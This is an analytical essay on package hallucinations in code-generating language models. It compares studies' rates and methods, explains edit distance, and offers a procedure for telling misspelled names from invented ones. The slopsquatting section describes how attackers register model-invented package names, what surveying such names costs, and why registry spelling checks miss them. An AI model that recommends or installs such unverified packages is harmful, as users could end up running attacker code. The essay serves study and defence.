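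A lookup can't show whether a package suits the task, so it wouldn't have caught the mistake when the oscilloscope user was told to install `pywfm`. Djire and colleagues tried to measure suitability by finding the ten packages whose descriptions best matched each task. On average, only about 15% of the recommended names were among them. The share of useful recommendations is probably higher, because ten packages can't cover every reasonable choice.

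### Mentions, generations and averages

After deciding which names are hallucinated, a researcher can calculate the hallucination rate in several ways. Suppose a model receives three prompts. Its first answer mentions ten packages, five of which don't exist. Its second mentions two real packages. It declines to answer the third.

- The per-mention rate is 5 out of 12, or 42%.
- The per-generation rate is 1 out of 3, or 33%, because only one answer contains a hallucinated name.
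- The average share per prompt is 17%, the mean of 50%, 0% and 0%.

The per-mention rate gives more weight to answers that list many packages. Djire and colleagues report both this rate and the average per prompt, and the two can differ widely. For the smallest Qwen model on Rust, 63.1% of mentions were hallucinated, but the average per prompt was 39.8%, because the model's longest lists also had the highest share of hallucinated names.

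The per-generation rate measures how often an answer contains a hallucinated name, which is closer to what a user wants to know. However, a model can lower this rate by mentioning fewer packages or refusing to answer.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on Python and 14 of them on JavaScript, using questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that a language model had written from package descriptions. The 576,000 code samples and the follow-up questions yielded 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were not in the registry. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, averaged 5.2%, while the open models averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript.

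Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are mainly useful as history. They also depend heavily on the method. An earlier test by Bar Lanyado put GPT-3.5 at 24.2% and GPT-4 at 22.2%, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05% for models of the same names.

Their method may have inflated the rates. When they asked which packages would help with a question, they told the model to begin its response with a package name. Many Stack Overflow questions need no package, so this instruction pushed the model to name something anyway, perhaps a standard-library module. They checked the names only against the registry lists, so such a module would have counted as hallucinated. The correction that Djire and colleagues calculated can't be applied to these figures because it comes from different models and prompts.

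The measured rates could also be too low. Attackers may already have registered some invented names by the time Spracklen and colleagues downloaded the package lists, and those names would have counted as real packages. For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound.

### The 2026 replication

Churilov ran the same prompts on five models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In the first three versions of the paper, Churilov compared the names with package lists from 2025. In version 4, from November 2026, Churilov checked the live registries instead and removed import names that belonged to real packages.

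| Model | Per mention, versions 1–3 | Per mention, version 4 | Per generation, version 4 | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The corrections lowered every model's per-mention rate by roughly a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 1,394 hallucinated mentions to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages. Another 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the older lists, and 44 were strings no registry would accept as a name, such as those containing spaces. The rest were 11 names whose status the checks couldn't settle and one spelling variant of a real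 package.

Import names were the largest correction for all five models. Only 54 distinct names accounted for 906 mentions, more than half of all those removed. A popular library whose import name differs from its package name appears often in correct code, so a small gap in the reference set can have a large effect on the rate.

The same corrections shortened the list of names that all five models hallucinated. Earlier versions reported 127 names, but Churilov could not reproduce that number, and the stored data yielded 139. Of these, 26 came only from correct import statements, 5 belonged to packages that already existed, and 1 was an extraction error. The checks were inconclusive for 3 more. That leaves 104 names, 88 in Python and 16 in JavaScript. Nearly a fifth of the stored list was correct code, although the names common to every model had seemed the most robust finding of the earlier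 versions. Models that have all learned the same correct import will agree on it.

#### Why GPT-5.4-mini comes both first and last

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest per-mention rate and the lowest per-generation rate. It produced the fewest hallucinated mentions, 982, but it also made the fewest package mentions overall, about 19,600, so 5.02% of its mentions were hallucinated. They appeared in about 860 of its 39,969 answers, or 2.15%.

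Refusals explain most of the contrast. Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code, which happened on 31.51% of GPT-5.4-mini's prompts. A refusal mentions no packages, so it doesn't affect the per-mention rate, but it counts as an answer without a hallucination in the per-generation rate. Excluding refusals raises GPT-5.4-mini's per-generation rate to about 3.1%, third of the five models.

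Neither ranking is very reliable. The per-mention differences between GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are small enough that they could be due to chance. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money, and the prompts it answered may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused.

#### Have models improved since 2024?

The percentages for the 2026 models match those for the best commercial models of 2024 but measure different things, which weakens Churilov's conclusion that the two groups perform at the same level. Spracklen and colleagues obtained about 3.4 package names per code sample from GPT-4 Turbo because they asked it for packages twice after it had written the code. The 2026 models mentioned between 0.5 and 0.9 packages per answer. A model that has to suggest extra packages probably names less familiar ones, so the 2026 models might have scored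 worse under Spracklen's method.

Two patterns also reversed between the studies. In 2024, the average rate was 21.3% for JavaScript and 15.8% for Python. In 2026, every model had a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Most of the 2024 models did worse on Stack Overflow questions than on the synthetic tasks, but all the 2026 models did better on the Stack Overflow questions.

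Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's more varied ones. The change in method could also explain at least part of both reversals. The table of import names covers only common libraries, so some correct Python imports probably still count as hallucinations. This is less of a problem in JavaScript, where import statements normally use the package's own name.

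The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would lower their hallucination rates. Comparisons among the models in the 2026 study are the most reliable, because they all took the same test. In that study, the rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with openly available weights, was within the range of the commercial models.

That doesn't extend to small open models. Djire and colleagues tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters across Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, and found overall per-mention rates between 16.1% and 47.9%. In each of the three model families they tested at two sizes, the larger model had a much lower rate. These are older models, but people still run models of this size on their own computers.

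### Why the Rust rate is so high

Rust programmers call their packages crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave six models 2,794 programming tasks and extracted 48,494 crate references from the resulting code. They classed 22.23% of these as hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, which is more than three times its rate in the 2026 replication on Python and JavaScript.

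Their reference set was fairly thorough. It included the crates.io registry, the crates that come with Rust and its compiler, and alternative names collected from the crates' own repositories. The extraction looks less reliable because their parser treats the first part of a path as a crate. That is right for `tokio::spawn`, but a Rust path can also start with a module or type. In a file that contains `use std::thread;`, `thread::spawn` correctly refers to the standard library, but the parser would treat `thread` as a crate.

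Zheng and colleagues report that 45.47% of the hallucinations were real modules, though elsewhere they say the share was over half. They interpret these cases as models mistaking a module for an external crate or failing to import it. Some surely are, but they don't mention the parser checking for an earlier `use` line. Without that check, valid code would count as a hallucination. They acknowledge that the parser may sometimes mistake other identifiers for crates.

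Their list of the ten most frequent hallucinations is further evidence of this. Five of the ten, which together occur 1,348 times, look like the names of standard Rust types, such as a set or a network listener, with an extra "t" at the front. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the extra letter. An extraction fault seems more likely than several models adding the same letter to unrelated types. Programs often store a tab character as a backslash followed by a "t". If the parser lost the backslash, the "t" would be joined to the first word of an indented line. This is an inference from the names, and only the raw outputs could confirm it.

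An extraction fault would also help explain the study's most surprising result, that hardly anything affected the rate. Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters had nearly the same rate, 20.41% and 20.07%. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, had no consistent effect either, whereas Spracklen and colleagues had found that in Python, open models produced more hallucinated packages than real ones at the highest temperatures. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little Rust in training for size to help. But when Djire and colleagues asked models to list Rust crates, size made a large difference in two of three families. The rate fell from 63.1% to 33.7% between two sizes of Qwen, and from 39.9% to 18.5% between two sizes of Gemma. Djire and colleagues tested different models, but a parser that miscounts ordinary code would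 produce rates that barely change with model size or temperature.

If 45.47% of the hallucinations in the main comparison were modules, the rate without them would be about 12%. This is only a rough estimate, because the percentage seems to come from a larger set of outputs. That set includes 13,332 occurrences that were not modules, while the main comparison found only 10,779 hallucinations in total.

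A bad crate reference in Rust code is also less dangerous than a bad install command, because Rust's package manager downloads a crate only if the project's `Cargo.toml` file lists it. A reference in the code alone just makes the build fail.

### Slopsquatting

In slopsquatting, an attacker looks for package names that models tend to invent and registers malicious packages under them. The next user who follows the model's advice then installs the attacker's code. Typosquatting, an older attack, works the same way but uses misspellings that people are likely to type.

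Once an attacker has registered a hallucinated name, checking whether it exists in the registry no longer catches it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) warn in *Package Hallucinations* that such checks can give false reassurance. Researchers who use an up-to-date registry list without checking creation dates will also measure a lower hallucination rate, because they count the names attackers have registered as real.

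Attackers cannot register some missing names, because PyPI prohibits certain names and npm lets organizations reserve a prefix that nobody else can use. Churilov sent the earlier version of the shared list to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket before publication. They judged that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names and 12 of the 18 JavaScript names.

The day after that disclosure, Churilov accidentally published the list in a public code repository, where it stayed for six months. This created a natural experiment on whether publicity attracts registrations. By November 2026, somebody had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each group. In a comparison limited to similar names, all hallucinated by at least four models, there were no registrations among 87 published names and 2 among 101 unpublished ones.

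The experiment is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe, because it could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. There is also little sign that many people saw the list, since the archived copy had just 20 downloads.

The 1% figure doesn't measure attacks either. Of the 25 new packages, one had a malware record and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to keep attackers out.

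At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed. For 13 of these names, npm had put a harmless placeholder in its place. A test that only checks whether a package exists would accept those 13 names, even though the placeholder is not the package the model's code needs.

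## How can a misspelled name be told from an invented one?

An existence check rejects both `statistics.maen` and `statistics.trailing_mean`, because the library contains neither name. Swapping two letters fixes the first, but the second calls a function that somebody may still have to write. The errors also suggest different causes, since a model that produces `maen` probably had the right name available, while one that produces `trailing_mean` may have had no correct name to produce.

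Most attempts to tell a misspelled name from an invented one start with spelling, since a wrong name very close to a real one looks like a typo. This works well for a module with 20 functions but badly for a registry with a million packages.

### Computing edit distance

A program computes the edit distance between two strings, also called the Levenshtein distance, by filling in a table. The entry D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other, and it depends on three neighbouring entries:

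D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

The first option deletes a character and the second inserts one. The third pairs up the two current characters, where c is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Here is the table for turning `maen` (down the side) into `mean` (along the top):

| | start | m | e | a | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
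| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| n | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right entry is the distance between the full names, which is 2.

People often swap neighbouring letters when they type, so a variant called the Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap as one edit. It adds a fourth option, D(i−2, j−2) + 1, when the last two characters of one string are those of the other in reverse order. `maen` has `ae` where `mean` has `ea`, so the distance between them falls to 1.

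Turning `trailing_mean` into `mean` takes nine deletions, but turning it into `harmonic_mean`, the closest function name in the `statistics` module, takes only seven edits. `harmonic_mean` computes a different kind of average, so a spelling corrector that always chose the nearest name would produce a program that runs but returns about 32 for the readings 20, 30 and 100, instead of 50. A corrector therefore needs a cut-off distance beyond which it makes no correction.

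The cut-off should depend on the length of the name, because two edits change half of `maen` but very little of a 20-letter name. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer name is a common adjustment, but here it gives 0.50 for `maen` and 0.54 for `trailing_mean`, so it barely separates the two. Counting a swap as one edit widens the gap, giving 0.25 and 0.46.

### The distances in three studies

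Three of the package studies measured how far each hallucinated name was from the nearest real one.

| Names counted | Within 2 edits | 3 to 5 edits | 6 or more edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76,489 distinct Python names, 2024 study | 13.4% | 37.9% | 48.6% |
| 13,332 occurrences of 5,647 Rust names | 40.8% | 45.7% | 13.5% |
| 104 Python and JavaScript names that all five 2026 models hallucinated | 77.9% | not reported | not reported |

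The first row comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who conclude that most hallucinated names aren't simple typos. That seems right, because it is hard to mistype a name by six characters. But edit distance can't support their further suggestion that names ten or more edits away probably share no theme with the real name. Raj and Sahu list invented packages such as `pyyamlplus` and `groqclient`, which are four and six edits from the real packages `pyyaml` and `groq`. Both obviously build on the real names, and a longer addition would have increased the distance without weakening the connection.

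Zheng and colleagues found much smaller distances in Rust, with 86.48% of occurrences within five edits of a real crate. They conclude that models tend to produce slight variations of real names. Part of the difference from Python may arise because they counted every occurrence, which gives frequent names more weight. Short names also produce small distances. Four edits are enough to turn `tu32`, one of the most frequent hallucinations in their study, into any other four-character name.

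In their most prominent pattern, which accounts for 32.96% of occurrences, the hallucinated name lacks a hyphen that the nearest real crate has, as with `httpresponse` and `http-response`, or `genericarray` and `generic-array`. This may be weak evidence of how models spell. Names in Rust code can't contain hyphens, so programs refer to the crate `generic-array` as `generic_array`. Rust programmers also write type names with each word capitalized and no separators, and `GenericArray`, `TokenTree` and `ServiceBuilder` are all real types in Rust libraries. In lower case, they match three of the four examples that Zheng and colleagues give. A parser that mistook types for crates, as theirs probably did in other cases, would report missing hyphens in correct code.

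They also report that among names within three edits of a real crate, 59.6% share a prefix with it and 69.5% share a suffix. They take this as a sign that models build names systematically from existing ones. But two names that differ by at most three characters usually have the same beginning or the same end, however they were produced.

Churilov found that 54 of the 104 shared names were a single edit from a registered package, and 81 were within two edits. These look like the best candidates for typos in any of the three studies. But Churilov stopped using a distance of two edits as a criterion, because so many names are registered that being that close to one is not very informative.

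### Close by chance

Two package names can easily be close in spelling without either being a misspelling of the other. In 2026, PyPI held about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. If names can contain lower-case letters, digits and hyphens, a typical eight-character name has about 600 possible neighbours within one edit and more than 100,000 within two. Most of these strings are gibberish, but package authors prefer short, pronounceable names, and models tend to generate them too.

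Zheng and colleagues list `myenum` as a near miss for the crate `tyenum`, one edit away. But `MyEnum` is the kind of placeholder that programmers use for a type in an example, often one they define a few lines earlier, so a model is very unlikely to have been trying to write `tyenum`.

To find out how many close names are typos, a researcher would need to know how many would be close anyway. This requires a baseline of plausible names that nobody derived from a misspelling:

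1. Build a set of comparison names with the same lengths and style as the hallucinated ones, for example by splitting real package names into parts and recombining them at random.
2. Remove any that exist, then measure the distance from each remaining name to its nearest real package, using the same registry list.
3. Compare the share of close names in the two sets.

Strings of random letters would make a poor baseline. Almost nothing in a registry resembles `xqvzkwpd`, so any plausible name would look suspiciously close to a real one by comparison. Comparing real package names with each other would err in the opposite direction, because developers often name a package after an existing one on purpose.

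The share of misspellings can be estimated from h, the share of hallucinated names within one edit of a real package, and b, the same share among the comparison names. If every misspelling is within one edit, and the other hallucinated names are as likely as the comparison names to be that close, the share of misspellings is (h − b) / (1 − b). For Churilov's shared names, h is 52%. If b were 10%, 47% of those names would be misspellings. That would fall to 20% if b were 40%, and to 4% if b were 50%. Even this estimate could be too high, since a name can be close to a real package's for other reasons. For example, it may be the name of a module, which can differ slightly from the name of its package.

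None of the three studies reports such a baseline, so the 54 names could include many typos or hardly any. Research on malicious packages gives a rough idea of how often real names resemble each other innocently. In *ConfuGuard*, Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) sampled real packages that an earlier detector had flagged for suspicious names but that contained no known malware. They judged 464 of the 601 they could still access (77.2%) to be benign, and the rest to be probable attacks that had not yet been launched. The detector also looked for similar meanings, so the figure can't replace a baseline, but it shows that a similar name is weak evidence on its own.

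Chance matches are rare when the reference set is small. Python's `statistics` module has about 20 functions, and only `mean` is within two edits of `maen`, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Whether the name comes back

If a model misspells a name because the random choice of tokens went wrong, the error should rarely recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a hallucinated package and ran each one ten more times. Of the original hallucinated names, 43% recurred in all ten runs, 39% in none, and 18% in one to nine.

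The researchers conclude that most hallucinations are repeatable, and were surprised that hallucinated names tended to recur either always or never. Their settings might explain this split. In the main experiment, they generated code at a temperature of 0.7 but asked the follow-up questions about packages at 0.01, at least with the open models. At 0.01, a model almost always picks the most likely token. One follow-up question contained only the original prompt, so its answer would hardly change between runs. The other contained the newly generated code, which would differ each time. If the repetition test used the same settings, names from the first question would tend to recur all ten times, and names from the second would often disappear. The paper gives these settings only for the main experiment.

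Their other tests also suggest that unlucky sampling isn't the main cause. If it were, excluding improbable tokens should have lowered the hallucination rate, but when they tried several ways of doing this, the rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference to OpenAI's models. The models' hallucination rates rose steeply only between 1 and 2, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4. Sampling accidents probably account for much of that increase, but few people use such high temperatures for code.

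A name that recurs across runs is unlikely to be an accident, but it could still be misspelled or invented. A model that learned a misspelling from its training text would repeat it in every run, while one that improvises a plausible package name might choose a different name each time.

Sometimes a model repeatedly invents packages for the same prompt but gives them different names. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models for package recommendations five times per prompt. Depending on the model, between 609 and 1,134 prompts led to nonexistent packages in more than half of the answers. They counted a prompt whether or not the same name recurred. If a prompt keeps producing invented packages with different names, the model probably lacks knowledge of packages for that task, and no single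 misspelling can explain the errors.

### Whether other models produce it

Two models are unlikely to make the same random typo, because a name can be misspelled in hundreds of ways with a single edit. When they produce the same wrong name, there is probably a common cause, such as similar training text or a shared naming convention.

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct hallucinated names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, although several of the models came from the same families. Churilov measured the overlap between pairs of newer models by dividing the number of names that both models hallucinated by the number that at least one hallucinated. The overlap averaged 0.22 and was highest, at 0.34, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which had 344 names in common.

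The 104 hallucinated names common to all five models make up under 5% of the distinct names in Churilov's data but 42% of the hallucinated mentions. Counting distinct names therefore mostly captures errors peculiar to single models, while counting mentions mostly captures errors that many models share.

Churilov suggests two causes for the shared names. Tutorials and posts may refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, and every model trained on them learns that name. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. For example, the web framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, which look like npm packages but come only as part of Ember's main package. All five models treated four such modules as installable packages. Edit distance doesn't help classify these errors, because the names are real but used in the wrong place.

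The Rust study fits this explanation. Pairs of models had an average overlap of 0.44 for hallucinated names that were really modules, and 0.16 for the rest. But if the parser counted correct references to common modules as errors, models would overlap on those names simply because they all write ordinary Rust.

Overlap can't rule out misspelling either. If a misspelling is common in public code, every model may learn it.

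### Where the parts come from

An invented name often has recognizable sources. It may combine a real package name with a familiar word, as in `sklearn-ai`, or describe the task in words from the prompt, as in `find_path_to_glob`. A typo rarely adds a meaningful word, so an addition such as `plus` or `trailing` is good evidence of invention, even when the name is only a few edits away from a real one.

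*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) tried to measure how the prompt influences hallucinated package names. It used BERT, an older language model, to turn each name and each word of the prompt into a vector, and counted a name as meaningfully linked to the prompt if it was similar enough to any of the words. Between 51.52% and 56.79% of the names met this threshold, depending on the model. This result also lacks a baseline. A name has many chances to resemble some word in a long prompt, and a real package that suits the task should often resemble the prompt too.

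Some names that look invented are real names from elsewhere. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prompted a Llama model for Python packages that work with tools from ECMWF, a European weather forecasting centre. Its output included `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`. They found neither among valid Python packages, but `ecmwfr` is a real package for R, a language for statistics. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes a similar case that Bar Lanyado discovered. Model outputs repeatedly included the instruction `pip install huggingface-cli`. `huggingface-cli` was a real command, but no package had that name until Lanyado registered a harmless one, which received 30,000 downloads in three months.

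An exact match in another language's package registry can also be a coincidence. In the 2024 study, hallucinated Python names matched JavaScript packages about 23 times as often as R packages. Spracklen and colleagues conclude that JavaScript is the only significant source of confusion between languages. But npm, the JavaScript registry, had more than 5 million names at the time, so any plausible name was much more likely to match a package there by chance than one in R.

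For functions, the rest of the call is often more informative than the name. If a model writes `statistics.trailing_mean(values, n)`, it passes the whole list and the number of readings to average, so the function would have to select the last n readings itself. Changing the name to `mean` would cause another crash, because `mean` accepts only one argument. `statistics.maen(values[-n:])` passes what `mean` needs, which suggests a misspelling. A package name has no arguments, but the functions that the code calls afterwards can identify the intended package.

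### Typing errors and typosquatting

People mistype names when a finger hits a neighbouring key, repeats a letter or arrives too early, and the result is usually an edit or two from the right name. A language model chooses tokens instead of pressing keys. A common word like `mean` is often a single token, so to write `maen` a model would have to choose a different token, such as `ma`, and then continue with `en`. Models should therefore swap letters less often than people do, and exchange or omit whole parts of a name more often.

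*VulLibGen* (2023) uses a language model to name the packages a security flaw affects, then replaces each generated name with the closest real one. When measuring closeness, it gives insertions, deletions and replacements different weights, because models change names by tokens rather than characters. The method suits tasks where a real package certainly exists, but it can't detect an invented name because it always returns a real one.

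Models can reproduce human misspellings learned from training text, and they can also get a name wrong by spelling it correctly. Suppose a project contains a function called `recieve_data`, and a model calls `receive_data`. The model has spelled the English word correctly but misspelled the function's name, so the call refers to a function that doesn't exist in the project.

The two kinds of error lead to different attacks. A typosquatter starts from the real name of a popular package and can list its likely misspellings without seeing anyone make them. *ConfuGuard* lists examples such as `crypt` for `crypto` and `colourama` for `colorama`. Some imitations are easy to confuse with the original even though they differ by many edits, such as `nmap-python`, which is ten edits from `python-nmap`.

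A slopsquatter usually can't find package names by misspelling real ones, because nearly half of the hallucinated names in the 2024 study were six or more edits from any real package. The attacker has to prompt models and collect the names they invent. This isn't a serious obstacle, since Churilov estimates that a survey on the scale of the 2026 replication costs about $1,160. Defences based on spelling, such as the similarity checks that npm and PyPI apply to packages, will therefore miss most of the names a slopsquatter would choose.

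### Errors in copying

Sometimes the name is in the prompt, for instance in a file from the user's project, and the model can copy it instead of recalling it from training. An error in copying would be the closest equivalent to a human typo.

Frontier models make copying errors, but mainly on unusual text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on reproducing long sequences of two symbols and turning lists of measurements into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial share of inputs. A further test used 1,000-symbol sequences made by repeating a short block and changing some symbols at random. The more blocks remained intact, the less accurate the copies were.

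*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) tested how well models copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters, comparing random letters, blocks of repeated letters, and a single repeated character. According to the summary in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), frontier models copied the random strings almost flawlessly. When the input was one character repeated 300 times, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters in one case and 224 in another. One suggested explanation is that a model copies by finding an earlier passage that matches the last few tokens it wrote, then producing whatever came next there. Repetition makes this unreliable because several passages match.

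Identifiers are short and rarely repetitive, so these results suggest that strong models seldom miscopy a single name. Errors could be more common in projects with many similar names. For example, `load_user_config` and `load_user_context` both start with `load_user_con`, so if a file contains both, a model that matches only recent text might continue with the wrong ending. It would then write a real name in the wrong place, and the mistake would pass any check that the name exists. None of these experiments tested identifiers in this way.

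Small models make errors on more ordinary material. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, along with random strings that resembled security keys. Common errors included replacing a token with a plausible but wrong one and continuing past the end of the passage.

For each token, they also compared the model's score for the correct token with its score for the best alternative. Correct copies usually had a large margin. At substitution errors, the correct token often scored only slightly below the one the model chose. This suggests a possible test for misspellings. If a real name was a close second at the point where the wrong name first differs from it, the model probably had the right name available. For an invented name, the leading candidates may not include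 a real one. The test requires access to the model's scores, and nobody seems to have tried it on unresolved names.

### Whether the model can recognize a bad name

Models can often identify a nonexistent package when asked. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models real and hallucinated names and asked whether each name was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama did worse because it accepted most names as valid.

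Spracklen and colleagues interpret this as models detecting their own error patterns. But GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on names that other models had hallucinated (precision and recall of 0.91) than on its own (0.89 for both). A simpler explanation is that it recognizes familiar package names and flags the rest. That would flag `pyyamlplus` and a misspelling equally well, so it wouldn't tell them apart.

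Other researchers examine a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A small classifier can learn to predict from these numbers whether the output is sound. Klassert reviews research that found little useful information in the early layers and much more in the middle and later ones. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) cites evidence that such signals exist for code as well as prose, and *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites similar evidence for models choosing a software tool. These classifiers assess a whole output or choice, so they don't show whether a particular name is unknown or misspelled.

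BOUND, a method from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, works closer to the level of individual names. It compares how strongly a model favours hallucinated and real package names at the start of its answer. It then finds the five components that most influence this preference and trains a small adjustment to them on 50 prompts. On other prompts, the share of recommended packages that didn't exist fell from 44% to 15%, averaged over three models. About 80% of answers still contained at least one real package.

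They argue that hallucination isn't simply a lack of knowledge, since a model can recommend real and invented packages in the same answer. That doesn't follow, because a model may know general-purpose packages but none for weather data. The improvement on new prompts is better evidence that the models had some unused information about which names are real. However, the adjusted models may also have learned to recommend safer, better-known packages, and the measure didn't check whether the packages suited the task. The distinction between real and invented names also doesn't seem to be confined to a few components, since adjusting five chosen at random still lowered the rate to about 22% in a smaller test, compared with 15% for the selected components.

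### A procedure for a single name

For one unresolved name, the evidence in the code usually matters more than the statistics. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Confirm that the name is unresolved, using the right library version and date and including everything the project defines.
2. Search for the exact name in other modules, among commands and import names, and in other languages' registries. If the code clearly means one of these, the name is misplaced.
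3. List the real names within an edit or two, counting a swap as one edit and ignoring capitals and separators. Use a stricter limit for very short names. In a registry, keep only packages that suit the task, because many others will be close by chance.
4. Put each candidate into the code. Check that the arguments fit, that later lines can use the result, and that the program does what the user asked.
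5. If exactly one candidate works, the name is misspelled. If none does, it is invented.

Step 2 classifies `math.mean` as a misplaced name. `maen` reaches step 5 with `mean` as its only candidate, so it is misspelled. `trailing_mean` has no candidates at step 3, so it is invented, even if replacing it with `mean` happens to repair the program. Rerunning the prompt or trying other models can help explain an error but shouldn't change its label.

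Sometimes it is impossible to tell whether a name is misspelled or invented. Suppose a model writes `statistics.sstdev`. Python has `stdev`, the standard deviation of a sample, and `pstdev`, the standard deviation of a whole population. Both are one edit away and accept the same arguments. The first `s` could be a repeated letter in `stdev` or a wrong letter in `pstdev`. The model may also have assumed that a function existed whose first letter stands for "sample". Unless the user specified which kind of deviation they wanted, the code doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

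The procedure also cannot detect a misspelling that happens to be a real name. If the user needs `stdev` and the model writes `pstdev`, the name is wrong by one letter, but it resolves and the program runs. For the readings 20, 30 and 100, `pstdev` returns 35.6 instead of 43.6.

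## When is wrong code a near miss, and when is it a logic error?

A near miss is wrong code that a small local edit would fix. A logic error is code that runs but doesn't do what the user asked. The first term describes the size of the fix and the second describes the error's effect, so the same line can be both. Examples are `pstdev` written for `stdev`, and `statistics.median` in the running example.

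| What the last line uses | Character edits to repair it | Token edits to repair it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `statistics.maen` | 2 | 1 | crash on every input |
| `statistics.trailing_mean` | 9 | 1 | crash on every input |
| `math.mean` | 8 | 1 | crash on every input |
| `statistics.median` | 2 | 1 | wrong answer on some inputs |
| `values[:n]` | 2 | 2 | wrong answer on some inputs |

A token here is a unit of the programming language, such as a name, an operator or a bracket, not one of the text fragments that a language model processes. Tokens are a better unit than characters for measuring repairs, because replacing a long name is no harder than replacing a short one.

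One or two token edits repair each of the five lines, so all five are near misses. That includes the invented name `trailing_mean`, because the code passes it exactly what `mean` needs. If the model had written `trailing_mean(values, n)`, the repair would take five token edits. Only the last two rows are logic errors.

Definitions based on an error's effect can overlap in Python. *SemanticForge* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a logical hallucination as code that compiles but fails a test, and a schematic hallucination as code that breaks a constraint such as a function's signature. The typo `statistics.maen` meets both definitions, because Python compiles the file without checking whether the function exists.

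### Distance to a reference solution

Most collections of programming tasks include a correct solution to each task, so the easiest way to estimate the size of a repair is to measure the edit distance from the wrong program to that solution. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this distance for 557 wrong solutions to HumanEval tasks. The solutions came from six models released in 2022 and 2023, including GPT-4 and StarCoder. With comments removed, 84.21% of the wrong programs were more than 50 edits from the correct code, and 52.63% were more than 200. Wang, Zhou and colleagues concluded that most errors aren't minor slips.

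Later work with small models also found that failed programs were far from the reference solution. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, a 2025 paper on code repair, failed solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 135.6 edits from the reference on average. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a median distance of 59 tokens for 940 failed programs from a half-billion-parameter model. Those programs averaged only 74 tokens in length, and four of them were within four tokens of the reference.

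A program can be far from the reference just because it takes a different, equally good approach. Suppose the reference for the running example is `statistics.mean(values[-n:])` and a model writes `sum(values[:n]) / n`. The model's line is 19 character edits from the reference but only two from `sum(values[-n:]) / n`, which is correct and is itself 17 edits from the reference.

Wang and colleagues partly allowed for this. They identified 17 wrong solutions that took a different approach from the reference, and one researcher wrote a correct version of each to compare it with. But those 17 were only 3% of the programs, and two programs with the same approach can still differ in variable names and layout. Distance to a reference is therefore an upper limit on the size of the repair, and it can be much larger than the repair needed.

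### Minimal repair

The minimal repair is the smallest change that makes a wrong program pass its tests while keeping the program's approach. Finding it exactly would mean searching every possible edit, so researchers look for a small repair and treat it as an approximation.

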